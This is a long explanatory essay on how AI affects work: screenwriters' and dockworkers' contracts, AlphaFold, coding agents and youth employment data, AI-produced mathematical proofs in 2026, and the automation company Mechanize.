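### What screenwriters can refuse

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first rules on generative AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike against the Hollywood studios. Its next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, kept those rules and added one on training, though AI was one short item in it. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) contains the full text of the 2023 contract's article on AI, and the addition is in the memorandum of agreement that the WGA (2026) published.

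| Use of AI | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| A studio wants a writer to use a program that writes | The writer's agreement |
| A writer wants to use AI | The studio's agreement |
| A studio gives a writer AI-written material to work from | Disclosure to the writer, and pay as if the material did not exist |
| A studio wants a writer to use software that doesn't write, such as a plagiarism checker | Nothing; the studio can insist |
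| A studio sells an outside company the right to train a public, commercial AI system on scripts | Written notice to the guild, and a meeting if the guild asks (new in 2026) |
| A studio trains its own AI system on scripts | No specific notice or payment; both sides keep their legal rights |

The pay rule matters most for writers' incomes. Without it, a studio could generate a screenplay with AI and hire a writer to fix it for the lower rewrite fee. Translation agencies did almost the same when they introduced post-editing. The writers' contract lets the studio use AI, but the studio must still pay the writer at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the supplement for a writer who starts with no assigned material. The AI's draft also can't reduce the writer's credit.

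Article 72 does not expressly forbid a studio from filming an AI-written script without hiring a writer. The guild says in its summary that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", but this is true by definition because the contract reserves the term "literary material" for work by people. Studios also promise not to evade the pay rules by publishing AI-written material, but it is unclear whether that promise covers a film with no writer at all.

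The 2026 notice rule has larger gaps. It applies only if the studio receives payment and the buyer is "non-affiliated". Amazon Studios and Apple Development are bound by the contract, and either could let its parent company train on scripts without triggering the rule. If the guild receives notice, it can discuss "remuneration, if any". The studios refused a key demand for training payments, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

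Still, the WGA announced in April 2026 that 90% of the 4,738 writers who voted had approved the contract. They were voting on a package whose main gain, according to the guild's summary, was at least $321 million for a troubled health fund, so a writer who disliked the AI terms could have voted yes to keep health insurance. The vote is good evidence that writers preferred this contract to another strike, but weaker evidence that they were content with what it let studios do with their scripts.

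The contract also cannot bind companies that never signed it, and a strike against the studios would put little pressure on a developer such as OpenAI. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page, the guild joined a court brief in the *New York Times*'s case against Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2026, arguing that developers had trained AI models on its members' scripts without consent.

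Hollywood actors face more direct replacement. Their 2026 agreement requires a producer to bargain before using an AI-generated performer in a human role that an actor would otherwise play, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026).

### The people outside the room

Shippers and consumers had no vote on the port contract, though both would pay for slow ports. A small group of workers can impose large costs on them. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach, roughly 2% of the workforce there, were negotiating a new contract. Their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo (MarineLink, *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, 2026). More than 110 trade associations urged the two sides to settle (Schuler, *More Than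 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*, 2026), but they could do little else.

Future dockworkers had no vote either. Someone who joined in October 2026 started at $30 an hour, while a colleague with four qualifying years earned $54. The newcomer can reach the top rate after four such years, but the union's existing members set those terms. Access to the protected jobs can also be unfair. In a class action, workers at the port of Savannah allege that an ILA local split a hiring list and steered work to its leaders' family and friends, Law360's *Port Workers Urge Court to Keep Union Nepotism Claims Alive* reports. The local has asked the court to rule in its favour.

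Several details suggest the port contract protects dockworkers' income more than the public. It bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, although some people GAO interviewed thought remote operation was safer for the operator. The $10,000-a-day fines go to the fund that supplements dockworkers' wages. The Hollywood contract requires studios to tell writers, but not audiences, about AI-written material.

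This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a union contract as proof that a technology is good for society, but a weaker objection to giving workers a say. A dockworker replaced by a crane loses a lot, while millions of shoppers each save a little, and shoppers can also influence port policy through elections. The bans expire in 2030, so employers can try to bargain them away if they prove expensive.

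A deeper limit of bargaining as a model for general labour replacement is that it depends on employers needing their workers. The dockworkers won concessions because nobody else could unload the ships during their three-day strike in October. An employer with a system that could do all their work would have no reason to fear a strike. Workers would therefore have to secure any agreement before such a system arrived, and it would have to cover the whole economy, where no single union or employers' group can sign for everyone.

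### Why nobody bargained over AlphaFold

DeepMind released AlphaFold2 free of charge without negotiating with structural biologists, and few people complained. One likely reason is that the release gave nobody a new way to cut the biologists' pay. A crystallographer could ignore the predictions or use them as a starting point, and still had experiments to do. A subtitler whose agency switches to post-editing, or correcting machine translations, doesn't have that choice, because the agency decides both how the work is done and what it pays.

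Consent therefore seems to matter most when other people's use of a tool can take away a person's livelihood even if that person refuses to use it. By this test, AlphaFold2 needed little formal consent, although it made the expertise of a few prediction specialists less valuable.

The test is much easier to apply in hindsight. When DeepMind opened its database in July 2021, nobody could be sure that laboratories would keep solving structures at the same rate. Because of this kind of uncertainty, the port contract requires the employer to predict the effects in writing and allows the union to check them later. But under a similar rule for scientific software, AlphaFold2 might not have counted as minor technology, because it changed how crystallographers worked. Seven months of talks would then have kept its predicted structures from biologists who had no structure for the protein they were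 studying.

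## Software engineering: from assistant to substitute

Software engineers decide what a program should do, write the code, test it and keep it working after release. In 2021 AI tools helped with a small part of that work by suggesting the next few lines as an engineer typed. By late 2026 AI agents were writing most of the code at some companies, and they often finished tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. Coding tools spread from one task to most of a job in about five years, while AlphaFold2 has only ever predicted structures. Few software engineers have a union that could have bargained over the change.

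### From suggestions to agents

GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, offered a programmer a few lines of code at a time to accept or reject. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write a longer piece of code on request, but the programmer still had to paste it into the program, run it and report any errors to ChatGPT.

When an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, it searches the project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The agent is a general-purpose language model connected to software that lets it run commands.

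METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can finish on its own. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. At the faster pace, it would grow from four minutes to a full working day of eight and a half hours in a little over two years, after seven doublings.

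In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said he had not written any code for more than two months. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Cherny has a product to promote, but many other people now work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects showing agent activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

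### How much of the work Claude does at Anthropic

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is a share of code, so it includes work for which an engineer chose the task, gave the instructions and checked the result. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, up from low single digits in February 2025. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders already put the share above 90% if they included scripts and experiments. Some of the apparent rise between May and September may therefore come from a change in what the company counted as code.

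The volume of code is an even poorer guide to how much engineers get done. According to the filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Next Web reports that earlier in 2026, staff had estimated that their output was up about fourfold.

Knowing who leads the work is more useful for judging whether Claude is replacing people. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. These ratings may overstate Claude's role, and outsiders can't yet check them, though Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data. But if the ratings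 overstated Claude's role equally in both months, that bias can't explain the growth.

In late summer, Claude was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code, while people still led about three-quarters of its research and development. Other employers are probably further behind, since Anthropic makes Claude and its staff can use new versions first.

### Writing code and shipping it

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that agents will not take over the rest of the job. They divide software engineering into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that someone has checked and will answer for. Agents have sped up execution enormously but the other two parts very little.

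A study of 100,000 developers on GitHub found that agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases. A bottleneck in the rest of the work could explain the difference. If writing code takes up 23% of the work, making it instant raises output by only 30% (1/0.77 ≈ 1.30). Earlier studies found that developers spend from 9% to 61% of their time coding, so 23% is plausible.

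It also means demand for software would have to rise by only 30% to keep every engineer employed. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that demand will rise by more than that, because cheaper software leads to new products and more uses, as it has in the past. That argument gets weaker as agents take over more of the job.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing the deciding, but Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. In a typical Claude Code session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. But choosing the next step is also part of deciding, and in an internal test at difficult points in real research projects, Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

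Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a decision, every company can use it to do so, so the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones. This argument holds only while people are better than AI at the harder decisions. Their point about accountability is stronger, because a law can require a person to answer for a product however good the software becomes.

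### Young workers in American payroll records

If agents are replacing people, the effect should show up in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for it in records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. They followed the same firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up the occupation's tasks, and compared workers of the same age.

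Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment kept growing.

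The shortfall came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving. It appeared mainly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, not in those where they mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, so the shortfall was not confined to programmers.

A slowdown in hiring is harder to bargain over than layoffs. The students and recent graduates it hurts were never hired, so they have no contract to reject or employer to strike against. A union could ask for a minimum number of trainees, but an agreement that protects only existing staff would not help people still looking for their first job.

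In the version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. They do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and the gap halves when they account for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. But AI may itself be the reason degrees matter, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach.

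Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much larger in ADP's payroll records than in a national survey, at about 13 points compared with 2. The two sources give very similar figures for professional, information and financial services, so the finding is more reliable for that kind of office work than for the economy as a whole.

### Why the Danish results differ

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, and linked the answers to official records up to December 2024. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not. The results rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%.

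Workers' tasks did change. Of those who used chatbots, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI output. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, about 17% of users had new tasks of this kind, compared with 8% elsewhere.

The two studies differ partly because the Danish records stop before coding agents became common, while the American ones run for another 18 months. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the American gap was already large in 2024. The studies also measure different things. Average earnings and hours among people with jobs can stay flat while fewer young people get jobs.

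The most important difference is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters in the same occupations. They also found a decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive it. If chatbots were already doing young people's work, the workplaces that used them most would probably have cut back most on young workers.

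This is good evidence that chatbot use did not directly cause the early decline. AI could still have contributed, because a company can stop hiring juniors in the hope that AI will soon do their work, whether or not it has adopted the software. In a survey of over 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use.

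### Programmers' jobs in 2026

The number of American programmers is still rising, but slowly. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto studied a group of coding-intensive occupations that makes up about 3.7% of American employment. Employment in the group grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since.

Some of that slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ programmers. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many programmers there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them on its staff. Since ChatGPT's release, actual employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than this benchmark, which adds up to about 500,000 jobs over three years. They don't treat these as jobs that AI destroyed, because many of the people would have found other work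 and AI may have raised demand elsewhere. The estimate is also somewhat sensitive to which occupations are included. When they made the group of occupations a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the results stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

Hiring has fallen much further than employment. Rachitsky (2026) reports in *State of the tech job market* that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Employment can still grow if fewer engineers leave their jobs. Openings for engineers at technology companies grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% over the past year. Openings for product managers, who decide what to build, are at their highest in nearly four years. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, although companies are not hiring more product managers.

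The remaining openings seem to favour experience. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment fell 20%.

Economists have proposed several other causes:

- Interest rates: the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations falling after that date but before ChatGPT's release.
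- Pandemic over-hiring: technology companies took on many people in 2020 and 2021 and may not have needed more.
- Remote work: juniors learn more slowly away from their colleagues, so they are worth less to an employer.
- Tax: from 2022 American companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years.

These causes probably explain much of the initial fall in hiring, which began too early for AI to be responsible. They are less convincing for the years since. Young workers in exposed occupations had already lost their pandemic gains by November 2022, and their position kept worsening after interest rates peaked. Accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also barely changed Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate. AI has probably contributed to the decline since about 2024, when the gap that Crane and Soto measured began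 to widen, but nobody has shown how much.

There is little sign of mass layoffs. New York State asks companies that report large layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, and its cuts covered 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may prefer not to say yes, but the payroll records also show no rise in young workers leaving jobs exposed to AI.

### Why a tool may not stay a tool

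Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AGI. He agreed that an AGI acting as an agent would be dangerous but thought nobody needed to build one. His example of a tool, according to the online forum LessWrong, was Google Maps, which shows the driver a route but doesn't drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute replied that tool AI would be hard to specify and make safe for many of the same reasons as an agent.

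Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, raised a different objection in a 2016 essay, arguing that users and companies will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful, even if tools are safer. A tool has to wait for a person at every step, and a company that removes the wait can outcompete one that keeps it. Branwen also argued that agents would become more capable, because they can try something and learn from the result.

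Coding has gone largely as Branwen predicted. Copilot was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it suggested code and the programmer decided whether to use it. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and an engineer needs two minutes to check each one, or 100 minutes in total. If an agent carries out all the steps and the engineer spends 20 minutes checking only the finished work, the engineer can get through five times as many tasks. Branwen's second argument also applies to code, because an agent can run a test, see that it fails and try again within seconds.

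Karnofsky was right that code-completion tools were useful without being agents. Companies built agents anyway because agents were worth more. People still closely direct many coding agents, and Aguirre would still count some of these agents as Tool AI.

Directing agents closely takes a lot of effort, though. Simon Willison, a well-known developer, says that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. In a study of developers who volunteered to have their sessions recorded, only 44% of the code that agents produced made it into the finished work. In vibe coding, where people let the agent write code without reviewing it, the changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The exact numbers may not apply to developers who didn't volunteer. Still, tired engineers and employers who want faster work both have a reason to let code go unchecked.

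Narayanan and Kapoor regard badly supervised agents as rare, and expect liability law and professional norms to keep them rare. They admit that there is no good data on how often people fail to supervise agents. Most software has no equivalent of the payment rule that keeps American radiologists reading scans. Where no law requires supervision, Branwen's argument seems the better guide to what companies will do.

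### AlphaFold as one step in an agent's work

AlphaFold2 can't become an agent by itself, because it only predicts structures. But a general-purpose agent can use it as one step, just as a coding agent runs a testing program. The agent could pick a protein, request a prediction, read the confidence scores and choose which protein to try next. AlphaFold2 would be as narrow as before, but a scientist would no longer choose each question or look at each answer. Isomorphic Labs already combines its drug-design engine with agents.

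The pressure to remove the scientist is weaker in biology than in software because experiments are slow. If a software test takes one minute and an engineer's check takes ten, removing the check makes each round 11 times faster. If an experiment takes 14 days and a scientist's review takes one, removing the review saves one day in 15, or about 7%. The pressure is greater for work that needs no laboratory, such as sorting thousands of computer-designed proteins before anyone makes one. Prediction takes minutes in such work, so a person's review could easily be the slowest step.

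An agent that uses AlphaFold2 also needs its own safety evidence, because even confident predictions are sometimes badly wrong. A crystallographer who starts from a bad prediction will usually notice when it doesn't fit the data, but an agent could base hundreds of further designs on it before anyone ran an experiment.

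## Mathematics in 2026: general models and the central work of a field

Pure mathematics has no laboratory experiments to slow an agent down. In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose models settled several questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. AlphaFold2 had taken over a laborious step that most biologists were happy to skip, but many mathematicians value proving theorems above all their other work, and the field gives its prizes and prestige to whoever proves them first.

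### Four results from one autumn

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous agents, running on an unreleased model, had shown that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that the solution follows a strategy close to one that three mathematicians, Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, had already suggested.

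On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, about 10^30 for 100 variables. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but under the hypothesis the exponent must always grow in proportion to *n*. In the new algorithm it grows more slowly. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal version of Claude had found the core algorithm with no human input.

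OpenAI's announcement also covered quantum Yang-Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and OpenAI's model supplied one. A committee of five outside experts checked the proof, and *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that it passed. The proof settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to a Yam News report on the prize problems.

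The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extends to complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from a standard estimate. If Riemann was right, the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of *x*. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

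Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and published no readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose volunteers maintain Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

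Few scientific results are checked so thoroughly so quickly, but the checks cover only the proof and give no evidence about whether the model that produced it is safe.

### General models and narrow ones

All four results came from general-purpose models or from agents built on them. Douglas and colleagues describe the Yang-Mills proof as "LLM produced", meaning produced by a large language model. The companies may have given their unreleased models extra training in mathematics, but unlike AlphaFold2, none of these models is limited to fixed kinds of input and output.

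Narrow systems for mathematics did exist. DeepMind's AlphaProof came within one point of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as Alex Kontorovich recalled in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. Lean's checker is also narrow, since it can only confirm proofs, not come up with them.

The amount of human guidance varied widely. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) contrasts the months of expert work Alpöge did with Claude and a batch of 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge says he chose the direction and Claude outpaced him near the end.

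### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed it, and by 16 September it had more than 7,200 signatures.

The medallists concede that language models can now solve major problems in many areas of mathematics, and that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study. But they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, which they consider harmful to the field.

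They argue that solving a problem was only ever a proxy for understanding. For generations, nobody could solve a famous problem without first understanding something new, so a solution was a reliable sign of insight. Other mathematicians then studied the new method, simplified it and eventually put it in textbooks. A model can produce a solution without giving anyone that insight, so a solution is no longer a reliable sign of it. Similarly, exam marks measure learning only if students answer the questions themselves.

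The medallists also fear that understanding will suffer. Students develop their skills on problems chosen for that purpose, and new ideas need people willing to develop them. The medallists warn that an ever faster supply of "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground". In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares the worry to what happened to libraries. He recalls that people looking for one book used to find a better one on the same shelf, and that they lost this way of discovering things when they began to search online.

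The results so far support the medallists only in part. The Riemann proof fits their description well. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. But Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of OpenAI's. Other results fall in between. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted proofs from November by how "digested" they were, and only one came with a properly readable paper. People can evidently learn from a machine's proof, but learning from a very long one may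 take years.

### Credit and the Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had already tried to agree on rules for AI. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which reserves credit for humans. Tao acknowledges that its organisers consulted more widely than the medallists had time to. The AI companies have not followed it. OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

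Credit matters partly because it comes with duties. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps are new and which were already known. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting this in a batch of 372 results in 719 files, and says the work contains errors serious enough for a retraction. The Yang-Mills committee, which did not dispute the proof itself, also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind it.

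Companies could meet these complaints by writing better papers and citing more carefully. The medallists' main objection would remain, because a model can still solve a problem before any person understands it.

Neither declaration gives mathematicians any power to refuse. Hollywood's writers could strike against the companies that paid them, and they won a contract under which a studio's AI draft can't reduce a writer's credit. Most mathematicians don't work for OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have no work to withhold from those companies. Mathematicians did invite solutions to the Millennium problems by offering prizes, somewhat as structural biologists invited predictions by running CASP. But CASP's organisers wanted someone to automate the task, while the prizes were meant to draw attention to hard problems.

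### Mathematicians who welcome the results

OpenAI answered its critics in October by describing its manuscripts as "raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organising groups to study each result and advise on its release. The Yang-Mills committee found problems that a computer could not have found. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang-Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests. This process was an improvement on a rushed announcement, but it leaves much of the explanation to people outside the company.

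Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. If famous problems prove easy for machines, he considers that a discovery, not a loss. He works for one of the companies under criticism, but his point about human proofs is correct. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because nobody had read the 17 million lines before their release.

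M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher writing on the same site, agrees that understanding is the goal but blames mathematicians for relying on a proxy. He argues that universities have counted papers for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes to remedy this by giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had.

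Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, rejects the premise that understanding is everyone's main goal. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from people who seek understanding in order to solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand. He does not want to tell the problem-solvers, including himself, that their temperament is wrong. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, and he worries that the field is in jeopardy.

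If Gowers is right, the loss for some mathematicians is worse than the declaration suggests. Once a machine has solved a problem, people who wanted to solve it themselves have lost the chance, although anyone who wants to understand the result can still study the proof. Gowers has felt some of this loss himself. His group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by working out how people do it, and language models have removed one of the main reasons for that work.

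### Whether narrow tools are enough

General-purpose models reached the famous problems in mathematics before narrow tools did. Mathematics had looked like a good field for narrow tools because it meets Hassabis's conditions for a problem that suits systems like AlphaFold, and DeepMind had built a narrow prover. This matters to campaigners who want to stop AGI, because they would give up little if narrow tools could supply nearly all of its scientific benefits.

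Breadth is a likely reason. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians recorded most of those ideas in ordinary prose across thousands of papers, so a system trained only on formal proofs would probably have missed many of them. A task with a narrow output, such as a proof in Lean, can still require very wide knowledge.

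This does not prove that a narrow system could not have done it. AI companies have spent far more on general models than on theorem provers, and a laboratory with the same budget might have succeeded using only narrow systems. But people who think narrow tools are enough now have to explain why the next hard problem will be different.

This objection applies less to Aguirre than to campaigners who point only to AlphaFold, because his "Tool AI" includes research assistants built on general-purpose models. Alpöge's months of work with Claude had an expert in charge, roughly as Aguirre would want. But Aguirre would keep such models near human level, and a model that can outpace a professional number theorist on the Riemann hypothesis is well above that level in at least one field. OpenAI's use of 10,000 autonomous agents on Navier-Stokes is even further from what he would allow.

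Defenders of narrow tools can reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. A program like Lean can pick out the correct proof at once, and the company can use the same check to train the next model. Without a checker, someone would have to read 500 plausible arguments to find the five or so that work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, where no quick test can settle whether an answer is good.

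Even mathematics has an open-ended part. Douglas and colleagues explain that for a problem like Yang-Mills, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether that proof establishes the theorem OpenAI announced. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not match the accompanying written proof. So the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence that general models will soon be as good at choosing research questions or judging whether a theory explains anything as they are at proving theorems.

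But AI that is good only at verifiable tasks may still cause trouble. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of building better AI. This is a prediction, but coding agents have already improved quickly with the help of automatic tests. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) says that mathematicians can see for themselves, perhaps more clearly than other scientists, that the speed is worrying. On this view, the models are frightening because of the same generality that made the proofs possible.

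Outside mathematics, experiments limit how much any AI can speed up research. A 100-week biology project might include 60 weeks of laboratory work that nobody can shorten. If a general system did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take 60 weeks, making it about 1.7 times faster. Five narrow tools that each removed a five-week step would cut it to 75 weeks, or about 1.3 times faster. General AI's advantage over narrow tools is much smaller here than in mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but it doesn't disappear.

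The remaining argument, that the results can wait, is convincing for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, and the main immediate effect of the proof, as Romero notes, is that they can drop the words "if the Riemann hypothesis holds" from many theorems. The argument is weaker for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on and which was false. Many of their results about which problems are hard are now unsupported, and a delay would have left researchers building on a false assumption.

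Still, few people outside the two fields would have noticed if either answer had come 20 years later, whereas patients would notice a 20-year delay to a cancer treatment. The case for waiting is therefore strongest in mathematics, where general models have done best. It is weakest in medicine, where nobody yet knows how much faster general models would be than a good set of narrow tools.

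## Mechanize and the case for automating all work

In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a San Francisco company whose goal is "the full automation of the economy". They argue against settling for narrow tools like AlphaFold, which they think would do much less for patients than general AI, and less for everyone else too. But they accept a surprising number of the campaigners' premises.

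### What Mechanize sells

The founders had worked together at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) measured the company's potential market by what all workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Some people who had seen Epoch as a watchdog were furious. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, called Besiroglu "a traitor", according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025).

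Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI laboratories and doesn't train models itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the grade on each attempt determines how the training adjusts the model. Teaching software engineering this way requires an environment that imitates a workplace, with a program to work on, the tools an engineer would use and a way to grade the result.

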